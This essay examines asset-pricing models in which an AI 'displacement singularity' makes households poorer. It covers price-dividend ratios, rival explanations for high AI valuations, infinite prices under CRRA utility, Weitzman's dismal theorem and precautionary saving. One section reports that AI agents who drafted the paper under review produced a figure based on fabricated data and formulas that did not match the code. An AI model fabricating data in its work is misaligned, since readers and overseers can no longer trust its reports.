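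Putting Γ = 3.2 into Chen's closed formula would instead give about 76. The formula assumes that AI stocks sell at the same multiple after a singularity as before it, which would be right only if the next singularity also multiplied their dividends by 3.2. AI's fraction of all dividends would then go from 15% to 32%, then 68%, then 146%. In the model it goes from 15% to 32%, 46% and 56%, because each singularity leaves a smaller fraction for AI to gain. By the same subtraction, AI stocks sell for about 19.5 times dividends after the first singularity, not 26.5. Chen notes that the formula becomes less accurate as Δθ grows, and uses the exact method for the published table. The error is so large here because A is close to 1, where a small change in A changes A/(1 − A) a lot.

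With the same numbers, AI stocks in the model rise by about 135% and non-AI stocks by 20% when the singularity arrives, on top of ordinary growth. At the same time, the typical household becomes a quarter poorer.

The valuations depend heavily on Δθ, which Chen chooses rather than estimates from data. If Δθ were zero, AI and non-AI stocks would both sell for 15.25 times dividends. If it were 0.5, AI stocks would sell for 39 times dividends and non-AI stocks for 11.

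### A paper written by AI agents

Checking this arithmetic is more useful than usual because AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper. Chen wrote the preface and most of an appendix about how the work was done. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, started from a page-and-a-half outline. One agent planned improvements, another made them, and others ran 25 tests on the result. Chen stopped the final run after 36 rounds, with two tests still failing, and then corrected a few errors by hand.

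Chen reports that early versions had an opening figure based on fabricated data, formulas that did not match the code, and no mention of the condition under which prices are finite. The testing agents caught these errors, but Chen lists others that reached the final version. The agents failed to cite several relevant papers, including Andrews and Farboodi's, and treated consumption after extinction as zero when it would be cleaner to leave it undefined. A proposition about households blocking AI is also incorrect as written. Chen takes responsibility for this error because the outline should have excluded extinction from that part of the model, but says the testing agents should have noticed it.

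None of this undermines the price-dividend ratios. The subtraction above reproduces the table for every probability, both with no extinction risk and with Chen's highest value of 20%. But checking the numbers does not settle whether the assumptions are good, and Chen thinks the agents were weakest at that kind of judgement.

### How probability and extinction change the ratios

The table gives Chen's price-dividend ratios for both kinds of stock, with no extinction risk and with ξ at 20%.

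| Annual probability | AI stocks, ξ = 0 | Non-AI stocks, ξ = 0 | AI ÷ non-AI | AI stocks, ξ = 20% | Non-AI stocks, ξ = 20% | AI ÷ non-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

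The ratio for AI stocks rises faster at higher probabilities. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 0.5% adds about 5 to the ratio, and raising it from 0.5% to 1% adds 11. AI share prices could therefore move by 70% if investors changed their estimate of the probability by half a percentage point.

Extinction risk lowers both ratios, but it lowers the ratio for AI stocks more because most of their extra value comes from paying well after a singularity that people survive. Every ratio in the table is still above 9.5, the ratio for stocks if a singularity were impossible. In the baseline, a survivor's marginal utility and the jump in total dividends together make the stock market's payoff in a singularity that people survive 4.7 times as valuable as in an ordinary year. A higher probability of singularity would therefore reduce the market's total value only if more than about 79% of singularities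 ended in extinction. The paper does not report this threshold, but it follows from Chen's formula.

### How well the model fits

The model's stock prices are far too low relative to dividends. Its price-dividend ratios run from about 10 to 27, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, sold for about 94 times its dividends in May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Multpl's *S&P 500 dividend yield* lists a yield of 1.10% on 6 November 2026, or a ratio of about 91, and a record low of 1.06% in October. The model's ratios are closer to the historical average, since Multpl's long-run average yield of 4.2% corresponds to a ratio of about 24.

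Dividends understate what shareholders get, because companies now also return a lot of cash by buying back their own shares. Counting buybacks would narrow the gap. S&P Global's *Why Dividend and Capital Return Strategies Have Stood Out in 2026* (2026) gives a historical average yield of 1.83%, well below Multpl's figure, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which figure is used. But the model's interest rates are also too high, and buybacks cannot explain that. The implied risk-free rate is 12.8% without a singularity and 10.4% at p = 1%. (The earlier example of a quarter's fall in consumption gave 10.1%, because it left out the ordinary 2% growth in the year of the disaster.) Wachter and Wachter report that 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.7%.

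This failure has little to do with AI. Barro's model had almost the same interest rate until he added historical disasters. Chen leaves out wars and depressions, so the singularity is the only disaster the household fears. Adding them would lower the interest rate and probably raise the price-dividend ratios, but the household would still have a reason to prefer AI stocks.

A singularity probability high enough to explain the whole price level implies too large a gap between AI and non-AI valuations. At p = 2.5%, the formulas value the whole market at about 92 times dividends, which looks right, but they put non-AI stocks at about 30 times dividends and AI stocks at about 440. The AI multiple is nearly 15 times the non-AI one, while Chen regards a ratio between 1.3 and 2 as consistent with the evidence. At slightly higher probabilities, the formulas give no finite price.

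The model's equity premium is also wrong. Chen does not report expected returns, but they follow from the price-dividend ratios. The returns below are for p = 1% and no extinction risk.

| Asset | Expected yearly return | Return in a year without a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free bond | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Non-AI stocks | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| AI stocks | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| All stocks together | 9.2% | 8.7% |

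Stocks as a whole return less than the safe bond in this model. The equity premium is about −1.1%, compared with the 6.2% that Mehra and Prescott found in US history. Households accept the low return because every stock insures them against displacement. Real shareholders also worry about recessions and wars, when stocks fall along with consumption. A fuller model would have to include both kinds of risk, and the hedging effect would then reduce a positive premium rather than making it negative.

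Chen set out to explain why AI stocks are valued more highly than other stocks. As evidence, Chen notes that the NASDAQ Composite, an index with many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Chen concedes that the NASDAQ contains much besides AI companies, that the S&P 500 contains many AI companies, and that part of the difference reflects faster growth in earnings. The comparison also cannot show how far apart valuations are now, because that also depends on how far apart they were in 2015. And the model with a constant probability predicts that AI stocks lag behind other stocks for as long as no singularity happens, by about 4 percentage points a year in the table above. Technology stocks' long rise relative to other stocks is therefore evidence for this model only if investors were steadily becoming more worried about displacement.

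### Expected profits

The most ordinary explanation for high share prices is that investors expect high profits. Wachter and Wachter use a standard formula in which the dividend yield equals investors' required return minus the growth rate of dividends. They add a 5% equity premium to the 2.7% bond yield to get a required return of roughly 8%. With a dividend yield of about 1%, the formula implies that dividends grow by around 7% a year after inflation. In their model, a 4% annual chance of a boom that multiplies AI productivity by 2.7 would produce that growth without anyone having to fear displacement.

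The result depends on the assumed 5% premium. If investors saw stocks as a partial hedge and asked for a premium of only 1%, the same prices would imply dividend growth of about 2.6%. A high price can reflect fast growth or a low required return, and the price alone does not show which. Chen's account lowers the required return, but in Wachter and Wachter's, stocks pay off when everyone is already rich, so the equity premium rises by about 3 percentage points.

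In Chen's own model, expected profit growth explains part of the value of AI stocks. AI dividends grow by an expected 4.2% a year at p = 1%, against 2.2% for non-AI dividends, and investors would pay more for that faster growth even if they did not fear displacement. Changing φ while holding dividends fixed can separate this effect from the effect of that fear.

| Household consumption after the event | φ | AI stocks | Non-AI stocks | AI ÷ non-AI |
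|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down 25% (Chen's baseline) | 0.50 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Unchanged | 0.67 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Up 50% (household keeps its full share) | 1.00 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 1.04 |

Only the first row is in Chen's paper. When the household neither gains nor loses, AI stocks are about 22% more expensive than other stocks, only because their dividends should grow faster. The rest of the premium comes from fear of displacement. In the last row, the household can trade restricted equity and insure itself fully. The result supports Chen's claim that the premium would mostly vanish in that case.

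The premium alone is nonetheless a poor measure of fear, because a lower interest rate also raises it. If γ falls from 4 to 2, the household's marginal utility after a singularity is 1.8 times normal instead of 3.2, but AI stocks still sell for 1.8 times the multiple of other stocks. The lower γ also reduces the interest rate, so investors care more about AI dividends in the distant future.

### Uncertainty about a new technology

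Uncertainty about how good a technology will be can raise share prices even if the average forecast stays the same. If a company's profits grow at 5% a year for 20 years, they end up 2.7 times as large. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0% or 10% a year, profits end up either unchanged or 6.7 times as large, for an average of 3.9 times. The average is higher because growth compounds, so growing at 10% instead of 5% adds more to final profits than growing at 0% takes away.

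Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, build this into a model in which prices rise and then crash without anyone being irrational. A new technology appears, and a few small companies start using it. Investors watch the companies' results to learn whether the technology is worth adopting across the whole economy. While adoption is very unlikely, the ratio of a new company's market value to the capital invested in it contains the term

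exp(½ × H² × σ²)

where σ is the uncertainty about the technology's effect on productivity and H grows with the time left until investors get paid. At the values in their simulations, with σ at 4 percentage points and 29 years to go, the term comes to about 1.7. Uncertainty alone makes the new companies about 70% more valuable.

At this stage the risk is idiosyncratic, meaning it affects only the small companies and investors can diversify it away. As adoption becomes more likely, the technology starts to affect everyone's wealth, so the risk becomes systematic. Investors then demand a higher return for bearing it, and the uncertainty term changes sign. At γ = 4, adoption multiplies the exponent by −7. Good news about the technology at first raises prices by raising expected profits, but later it can lower them by making adoption, and therefore systematic risk, more likely. In the simulations,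 the technology starts with only about a 2% chance of adoption, so investors never expect the crash. People see a bubble afterwards because they study the few technologies that succeeded.

Pástor and Veronesi found patterns like this in US data. Between 1997 and 2002, the NASDAQ's volatility tripled and it doubled its beta, a measure of how strongly it moves with the overall market. Share prices reached their lowest point in 2002, which Pástor and Veronesi take as the date when large-scale adoption of the internet became certain. Railway stocks behaved similarly around 1857.

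Gutierrez and Ready (2026) challenge Pástor and Veronesi's prediction of a crash in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They reran the model with the original code and found that prices fall only when everyone must decide on adoption at one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting now, which makes the risk jump. If people can adopt whenever they like, the risk builds up smoothly and prices keep rising. Pástor and Veronesi had also studied flexible timing, but reported only the ratio of market value to invested capital. That ratio still rises and falls, because the capital grows faster than the price. Gutierrez and Ready also found that the profitability of NASDAQ companies fell sharply during the dot-com crash, whereas the theory requires it to rise. In the current AI boom, profitability and prices have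 risen together.

This criticism concerns the crash, so it doesn't undermine the idea that uncertainty makes young companies expensive. That idea could explain high AI valuations just as well as hedging does. The two theories differ on how widespread adoption affects investors. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, a representative investor adopts the technology only when they expect to be better off, and in an extended version the gains eventually go to workers. In Chen's, widespread adoption leaves the household worse off. A stock that does well when AI succeeds is therefore risky for Pástor and Veronesi's investor but insurance for Chen's household.

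### A bubble

Share prices may also be high because buyers expect to resell at a higher price, whatever dividends the shares pay. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026), in *From Innovation to Speculation*, report clear signs of this in most of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), concentrated in a few such as Nvidia.

Sensible prices can look like a bubble. The most widely used test for bubbles treats explosive price growth as a sign of speculation. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the hedging model's author) simulated markets with a new technology and no bubble. The test found a bubble in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to price-dividend ratios. The paper then estimated how much of real share prices productivity, investment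 in information technology and patents could explain, and tested what was left over. The dot-com boom still showed a bubble from December 1999 to March 2000. The AI rally of 2020–2025 did not, although Tesla and Apple showed some signs individually.

This does not rule out a bubble in the AI rally. A bubble can itself cause companies to invest more in technology, and the method would then count part of the bubble as justified. The paper likewise treats a positive result as strong evidence of a bubble and a negative result as weak evidence against one. Its list of explanations also leaves out fear of displacement. If investors gradually came to believe in a displacement singularity, Chen's table suggests that AI valuations would climb faster and faster, which is the pattern that bubble tests look for.

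Whether share prices are justified can also depend on what they lead companies to build. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, temporary optimism raises share prices, which encourages investment. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy accumulates so much capital that it stays in a high-capital state even after prices fall. If it ends too early, the economy returns to a low-capital state. Wages are higher in the high-capital state, so workers gain from sustained optimism instead of being displaced.

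### Returns on AI stocks so far

Investors should accept lower average returns on a hedge, so returns can help distinguish hedging from some rival explanations. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure weekly growth in AI use between January 2024 and April 2026. It also measures how closely each company's share price moved with that growth. Shares in the most exposed fifth of companies went on to return 0.604 percentage points a week more than shares in the least exposed fifth.

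That premium has the wrong sign for a hedge, and at about 37% a year compounded, it is far too large to be a normal reward for risk. In Chen's baseline, the expected return on AI stocks is 2.6 percentage points a year lower than on other stocks. Investors probably changed their minds during those two years, and Borri and colleagues mention revised expectations about profits as a possible cause. Rising fear of displacement would have a similar effect. If the perceived probability of a displacement singularity rose from 0.5% to 1%, AI stocks in Chen's model would gain about 70% and non-AI stocks about 20%. AI stocks would earn less than non-AI stocks only after that repricing.

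Over the five days around the release of a leading AI company's new model, the more exposed stocks gained 1.7% relative to the less exposed ones. This gain is also consistent with both higher expected profits and greater fear of displacement, so it doesn't distinguish between them. When Borri and colleagues dropped the weeks with such releases, the gap in returns shrank to 0.343 points a week.

The exposed companies in Borri and colleagues' study differ somewhat from Chen's AI stocks, since exposure was highest in retail. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of global AI use, and developers are probably overrepresented among its users. Borri and colleagues cite research by Tania Babina and others, which found that companies investing more in AI have higher market betas. A high beta would normally make a stock a bad hedge, but in Chen's singularity the whole market rises while households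 get poorer, so a worried household would want a stock that amplifies the market's movements.

Older technologies provide some support for the hedging idea. Borri and colleagues describe work by Leonid Kogan and Dimitris Papanikolaou, who inferred from differences between companies' returns that investors accepted lower returns on stocks that benefit from improvements in capital equipment. In a later model with Noah Stoffman, Kogan and Papanikolaou attributed this to the limited ability of innovators and other households to share risks, which is close to Chen's mechanism. Those improvements arrived in many small steps over decades, so the returns could average out over good and bad surprises. The AI data cover little more than two years, and nearly all of that period was good for AI companies.

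## Checking that prices and expected utility stay finite

Chen's formula for a stock's price-dividend ratio is A / (1 − A), where A is today's value of next year's dividend as a fraction of this year's dividend. The formula works only if A is below 1. Otherwise, each future dividend is worth at least as much today as the one before it, and their total value is infinite.

### The large case

Chen states this condition and shows that the large singularity violates it. Output rises tenfold, the household keeps only 5% of its former share of consumption, the annual probability is 0.5%, and 5% of singularities end in extinction. For a claim on all dividends,

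A = 0.9046 × (0.995 + 0.005 × 0.95 × 16 × 10) = 1.59

The 16 is the rise in the household's marginal utility and the 10 is the rise in dividends. Non-AI stocks alone have an A of 1.45, so they have no finite price either.

The paper gives a different reason for the infinite price. It calculates the household's marginal utility after the singularity as φ^(−γ) = 0.05^(−4) = 160,000, which leaves out the tenfold rise in total output. With that rise, the household's consumption falls by half rather than by 95%, and its marginal utility rises 16-fold. Chen's formula includes both φ and the rise in output, so the paper's conclusion is correct even though its explanation is wrong.

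The problem can go unnoticed in a numerical calculation. With A at 1.59, the formula gives a price-dividend ratio of −2.7, which is obviously wrong, but a program that adds up dividends over a fixed number of years gives a positive number. The first 10 years of dividends are worth about 270 times the current dividend, and the first 20 years about 28,000 times. A useful test is to lengthen the horizon and check whether the total converges. In the baseline with p at 1%, it converges to 15.25.

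The household's expected utility can be finite even when the stock price is infinite. In the large case, the equivalent yearly factor for utility is 0.93, and a claim on the household's own consumption would be worth about 14 times that consumption. Stocks are different because their dividends jump tenfold in the same event that halves the household's consumption.

Chen's condition is too strict for AI stocks because it relies on the approximate closed formula. In the baseline without extinction, it rules out a finite price once p exceeds about 1.2%. In the exact model, AI stocks have a finite price whenever the whole market does, which holds for p up to about 2.8%. In the large case, the limit is only about 0.07%.

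### One singularity or many

The price is infinite in the large case because singularities can recur. Each one multiplies the value of later dividends by 160. If there can be only one, stocks afterwards sell for 9.49 times their dividends, as they would in a world without singularities. The price-dividend ratio v of AI stocks before the event then satisfies

v = 0.9046 × [0.995 × (v + 1) + 0.00475 × 16 × 21.3 × (9.49 + 1)]

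where 21.3 is the jump in AI dividends. The solution is about 163. The table shows how the ratio depends on the number of singularities allowed.

| Most singularities allowed | AI stocks | Non-AI stocks | All stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 163 | 67 | 81 |
| 2 | 1,666 | 382 | 575 |
| 3 | 14,500 | 2,100 | 4,000 |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Any fixed limit on the number of singularities makes the price finite, but each extra one allowed multiplies the value of the whole market by about seven. If a modeller allows three instead of one because three seems more realistic, the market becomes almost 50 times more valuable.

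The assumption also matters in the baseline, where prices and expected utility are finite. With p at 1% and no extinction risk, allowing only one singularity lowers the ratio from 26.5 to 17.8 for AI stocks and from 13.3 to 12.0 for non-AI stocks. AI stocks are then about 50% more expensive than other stocks, instead of twice as expensive. Roughly half of the premium in Chen's main example therefore comes from singularities after the first.

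The one-off large case fits some market data better than the baseline. The whole market sells for 81 times dividends, fairly close to the figure of about 94 that Wachter and Wachter give for the S&P 500, and the risk-free rate is 5.3% instead of 10.4%. However, the price-dividend ratio of AI stocks is 2.4 times that of other stocks, which is outside the range Chen considers consistent with the evidence.

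### The condition for a firm

A firm that expects repeated booms can also have an infinite value. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI firms discount future profits at a fixed rate r and adjust their capital in proportion to productivity. Expected profits then grow as fast as expected productivity, and the firm's value is finite only if

1 + r > (1 − p) + p × b

where p is the annual probability of a boom and b is the factor by which a boom multiplies productivity. Their b is 2.69, so each percentage point of boom probability adds 1.69 points to expected growth. At their discount rate of 15%, p has to stay below 8.9%, and at 10% it has to stay below 5.9%. Their long-run estimate of 4% satisfies both.

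They also assume a 50% annual chance of a boom for two years. If that chance continued, it would violate the condition, because expected productivity would grow by 85% a year, far faster than any plausible discount rate. But two years of such growth add only a finite amount to the firm's value.

The 4% estimate comes from share prices, which Wachter and Wachter interpret using a discount rate of about 8%. At that rate, the estimate is close to the limit of 4.7%. Raising p from 4% to 4.5% would raise the implied price-dividend ratio from about 81 to about 250. Small changes in the price therefore barely affect the estimated probability, but raising the assumed discount rate by one percentage point would raise it by about 0.6 points.

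The firm's condition does not contain marginal utility, because r is fixed. When Wachter and Wachter derive interest rates, they switch to preferences under which a claim on all consumption sells for 49.5 times consumption, however likely booms are. These preferences rule out an infinite price for the claim.

### When the size of the loss is uncertain

Even with a single singularity, prices can be infinite if the modeller is unsure how bad it would be. Chen fixes φ, the fraction of its former share that the household keeps, at 0.5. Suppose instead that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average φ is still 0.5, but marginal utility is proportional to φ^(−4), so values near zero make its average infinite. Even an ordinary safe bond then has an infinite price.

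The table shows the effect of ruling out the lowest values of φ. The calculations assume that output rises by half, p is 1%, and there is no extinction risk.

| Assumption about φ | Average marginal utility after the event (before = 1) | Price today of a safe $1 next year |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 3.2 | $0.91 |
| Anywhere from 0.25 to 1 | 5.5 | $0.93 |
| Anywhere from 0.1 to 1 | 73 | $1.53 |
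| Anywhere from 0.05 to 1 | 554 | $5.79 |
| Anywhere from 0.01 to 1 | 66,500 | $591 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Few people have a firm view on whether the worst possible φ is 0.1 or 0.01, yet the bond costs almost 400 times as much if it is 0.01.

In *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, Geweke (2001) showed that the existence of expected utility under CRRA is "fragile" and can depend on small changes in the assumed distribution or in prior information. For example, expected utility is finite if consumption is lognormal with a known mean and variance, but it can become infinitely negative if people have to estimate the mean and variance from data.

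### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) turned this into a general argument about catastrophes. He was writing about global warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among the other risks the argument might apply to.

Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption, with present consumption set to 1. A safe unit of future consumption is worth

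E[M] = β × E[exp(−γY)]

If Y has a normal distribution with mean μ and known standard deviation s, this equals β × exp(−γμ + ½γ²s²), which is finite. But people have to infer s from a limited number of observations. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails.

A fall in consumption by a factor of e^x multiplies marginal utility by e^(γx), which grows exponentially with x. Under the normal distribution, the probability of such a fall shrinks even faster, roughly as e^(−x²/2s²), so extreme losses contribute almost nothing to average marginal utility. Under the Student-t distribution, the probability shrinks only as a power of x. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so beyond some point, larger losses contribute more to the average than smaller ones.

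The table shows probability density times marginal utility, relative to its value when consumption doesn't change. This example uses γ = 4, a scale of 0.25 for both distributions, and 10 degrees of freedom (roughly, 10 observations) for the Student-t.

| Consumption left | Normal | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 14% | Less than a billionth | 0.05 |
| 5% | Practically zero | 0.05 |
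| 0.7% | Practically zero | 0.65 |
| 0.005% | Practically zero | 170,000 |

With 10 degrees of freedom, the contribution to the average starts rising once consumption falls below about 8% of its present level. With 100, it starts rising only below about a hundred-billionth of that level. The average is infinite in both cases, so more data lowers the consumption level at which the rise begins but doesn't make the average finite.

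Weitzman's theorem requires that risk aversion stay above zero however poor people become, and that people learn the spread of outcomes from finite data, starting from beliefs that do not rule out very large spreads. It does not require a normal distribution. Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, D, and shows that E[M] grows without limit as D approaches zero. He therefore thinks a standard cost-benefit analysis without extreme outcomes may leave out the most important part.

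A singularity fits some of these assumptions well. We have no past singularities to learn the distribution of φ from, and the household's losses could be very large. But φ has a direct economic meaning, and people know something about the institutions its lower values depend on, such as pensions and public support.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are limited. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler version of the problem. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Multiplying it by marginal utility gives c^(k−γ), and the average is finite only if

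γ < 1 + k

Expected utility is finite under the weaker condition γ < 2 + k. The earlier example, in which every φ was equally likely, has k = 0, so marginal utility has a finite average only if γ is below 1. A fat tail therefore makes these averages infinite only if it is fat relative to the household's risk aversion.

To see how fat the tail is in practice, Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. About 11% of the ten-year periods included a fall of at least 15%, and 1.1% included a fall of more than half. His estimates of k were mostly around 4. He concluded that at k = 3 the answer would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show.

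This is not very reassuring for Chen's model, because it sets γ at 4, well within the usual range in finance. For the worst disasters, with falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus estimated k at only 2.36, which gives a limit of 3.36 on γ. That estimate is imprecise and depends heavily on the data for Liberia. Such estimates also usually describe the cumulative distribution rather than the density, and if Nordhaus's do, the limits are one lower.

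His other main objection is to the utility function. With CRRA utility and γ above 1, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could reduce consumption to zero, even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He also points out that the theorem doesn't include policy choices. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes may not affect which policy is best, even when expected utility is infinite.

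Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that the infinity is easy to remove by changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution, but the result is then a large finite number that depends on how the modeller removed the infinity. He added that Nordhaus used CRRA utility in all his own climate modelling, so rejecting it for its extreme results supported the complaint that such models are not robust.

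### A floor under consumption

Weitzman's own remedy is to base the lowest level of consumption on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. Let λ be this value divided by yearly consumption. If death has a utility of zero and life is worth living only above D, then

D = [1 + (γ − 1) × λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

Estimates of λ for individuals are about 100. With Weitzman's γ of 2, D is then about 1% of present consumption. With γ = 4, D is 15% and marginal utility is at most about 2,000 times its present level. Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher for the survival of civilisation, but he does not know how much higher. With γ = 2 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people would give up 33% of their consumption to prevent it if λ is 100, and 83% if λ is 1,000.

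### Bounded utility

Another option is a utility function that stays finite even at zero consumption. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, prove that expected utility is finite for every distribution only if utility is bounded. For E[M] to be finite as well, under common assumptions about risk aversion, marginal utility must stay finite as consumption approaches zero, which it does not under CRRA utility. They argue that the dismal theorem combines an incompatible utility function and distribution, and that with compatible choices their climate policies were fairly robust to reasonable changes in the inputs.

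Exponential utility, u(c) = −exp(−ac), is one function that passes. With a = 4, it has the same risk aversion as Chen's household at present consumption. Halving consumption raises marginal utility 7.4-fold instead of 16-fold, and losing all consumption raises it only 55-fold. The disadvantage is that relative risk aversion rises with consumption, so a household that became ten times richer would have a risk aversion of 40.

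### Which remedy solves which problem

Limiting the number of singularities does not help when φ is uncertain, because one very bad event is enough to make average marginal utility infinite. A floor under consumption solves that problem but may not give Chen's large case a finite price. Once the household reaches a fixed floor, its marginal utility stops rising, but expected dividends still grow by 6.3% a year because further tenfold jumps are possible, and the household discounts them by only 4% a year. Exponential utility fails to give a finite price for the same reason. If the floor rises by 2% a year, the price becomes finite.

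The table shows how each remedy affects both problems when γ = 4. The middle column assumes that output rises by 50% and that every φ from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

| Remedy | Average marginal utility after one event | Price-dividend ratio of all stocks in the large case |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Infinite |
| Only one singularity | Infinite | 81 |
| Fixed floor at 15% of present consumption (λ = 100) | 267 | Infinite |
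| The same floor, rising by 2% a year | 267 | 3,400 |
| Floor at 7% (λ = 1,000), rising by 2% a year | 2,700 | 30,000 |
| Exponential utility | 9 | Infinite |

These numbers support Weitzman's reply. Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 makes both answers roughly ten times larger, and replacing the lower floor with exponential utility cuts average marginal utility by a factor of about 300. A displacement model needs both a limit on repeated singularities and a limit on the household's worst loss. The second limit is easier to defend if it is based on what the household would still have without wages, such as a pension, a home or public support, than if the modeller chooses it to keep the answer finite.

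## Deciding how much to save

A household that fears a singularity can save in case its income collapses. How much it should save depends mainly on whether it expects the singularity to make it poorer, make it richer or kill its members.

### A two-period example

Suppose a household earns 1 now and 1 later. It gets no interest on its savings, cares equally about both periods and has a risk aversion of 4. Without a singularity it would save nothing, because its income is already even. Now add a 1% chance that a singularity changes its later income to y. If the household saves s, it consumes 1 − s now and either 1 + s or y + s later. The best s makes marginal utility now equal to expected marginal utility later:

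(1 − s)^(−4) = 0.99 × (1 + s)^(−4) + 0.01 × (y + s)^(−4)

Suppose the event cuts later income to 0.25. If the household saved nothing, the left side would be 1 and the right side would be 0.99 + 0.01 × 256, or 3.55. An extra unit of consumption would be worth about three and a half times as much later as now, so the household should save. Saving raises the left side and lowers the right side, and the two are equal, at about 1.46, when s is 0.09. The household therefore saves 9% of its income, 12 times its expected loss of 0.75%.

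If the event instead raises later income to 4, the right side at s = 0 is 0.99 + 0.01/256, or 0.99004. The household therefore borrows a little, with s = −0.00125. If the event kills the household, the last term disappears and s is −0.00126. In both cases saving falls by about 0.13% of income.

| Later income if the event happens | Saving now, as a percentage of income |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24.7% |
| 0.1 | 17.8% |
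| 0.25 | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.3% |
| 4 | −0.13% |
| The household dies | −0.13% |

The asymmetry arises because marginal utility cannot fall below zero. A 1% chance of a windfall or of death can lower expected marginal utility from 1 to 0.99 at most, while a 1% chance of poverty can raise it by far more. For the household to go back to saving nothing, extinction would have to be 255 times as likely as a fall in income to 0.25, 15 times as likely as a fall to 0.5, or about twice as likely as a fall to 0.75. A household could therefore reasonably ignore the precautionary motive if it thought extinction was more likely than the quarter loss in Chen's main case, but not if it might lose three quarters of its income.

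The household in the first row of the table might lose all its income, yet it saves only a quarter of what it earns now. Bond prices were infinite in the previous section, but here marginal utility stays finite as long as the household's savings survive the event, because they keep its later consumption above zero.

Saving also depends heavily on risk aversion. With a 1% chance of income falling to 0.25, the household saves 3.0% of its income at γ = 2 and 1.4% at γ = 1. At γ = 1 it would also respond more to a possible windfall, borrowing 0.4% of its income, and would borrow 0.5% because of possible extinction. The chance of poverty changes saving about 70 times as much as the chance of a windfall at γ = 4, but less than four times as much at γ = 1. Some of the models below use γ = 1.

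### From one household to the interest rate

One household can save more without affecting interest rates, but the whole population cannot. Every lender needs a borrower, so if everyone wants to lend, the interest rate has to fall. In an economy with no way to store goods or build capital, it falls until people are content to save nothing. If the event cuts later income to 0.25, the Euler equation then gives an interest rate r of 1/3.55 − 1, or −72% over the whole period. If the two periods are 30 years apart, that is about −4% a year. With the windfall or extinction, r is about +1% over the whole period, or 0.03% a year. In a real economy, people also respond by building more capital, so both saving and the interest rate change.

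The best-known argument about AI and interest rates predicts a rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider AI that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Either prospect gives people less reason to save, so lenders demand a higher return. With certain growth, the relationship is

r = ρ + g/σ

The Ramsey rule gives the interest rate as r = ρ + g/σ, where ρ (rho) measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, or how willing people are to move consumption between years. (This σ is different from the one for replacing labour with capital.) With CRRA utility, 1/σ equals γ. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1, so growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction risk has the same effect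 as extra impatience, so it also raises the interest rate.

The 31% figure assumes people are certain that growth will reach 30%. A small chance of such a boom raises rates only slightly. If people see a 1% chance of 30% growth next year and otherwise expect 2%, the one-year rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points under the same settings. Even a 1% chance of extinction or unlimited plenty, the extremes in the earlier bond example, adds only about one point. This one-point limit also applies to the annual yield on longer bonds, as long as the yearly probability stays at 1%.

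The size of the boom is also uncertain. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving very quickly but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. With the settings above, growth of 4.5% implies an interest rate of 5.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points higher than the rate implied by growth of 2%.

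### Exceptions to the rule

Chow and colleagues find the same positive link between growth and interest rates in several kinds of models, including ones with overlapping generations and ones where people cannot insure their incomes. They also describe cases where the link can fail.

One is a change that makes the future both better on average and more uncertain. If consumption growth has a lognormal distribution, the Ramsey rule gains a third term:

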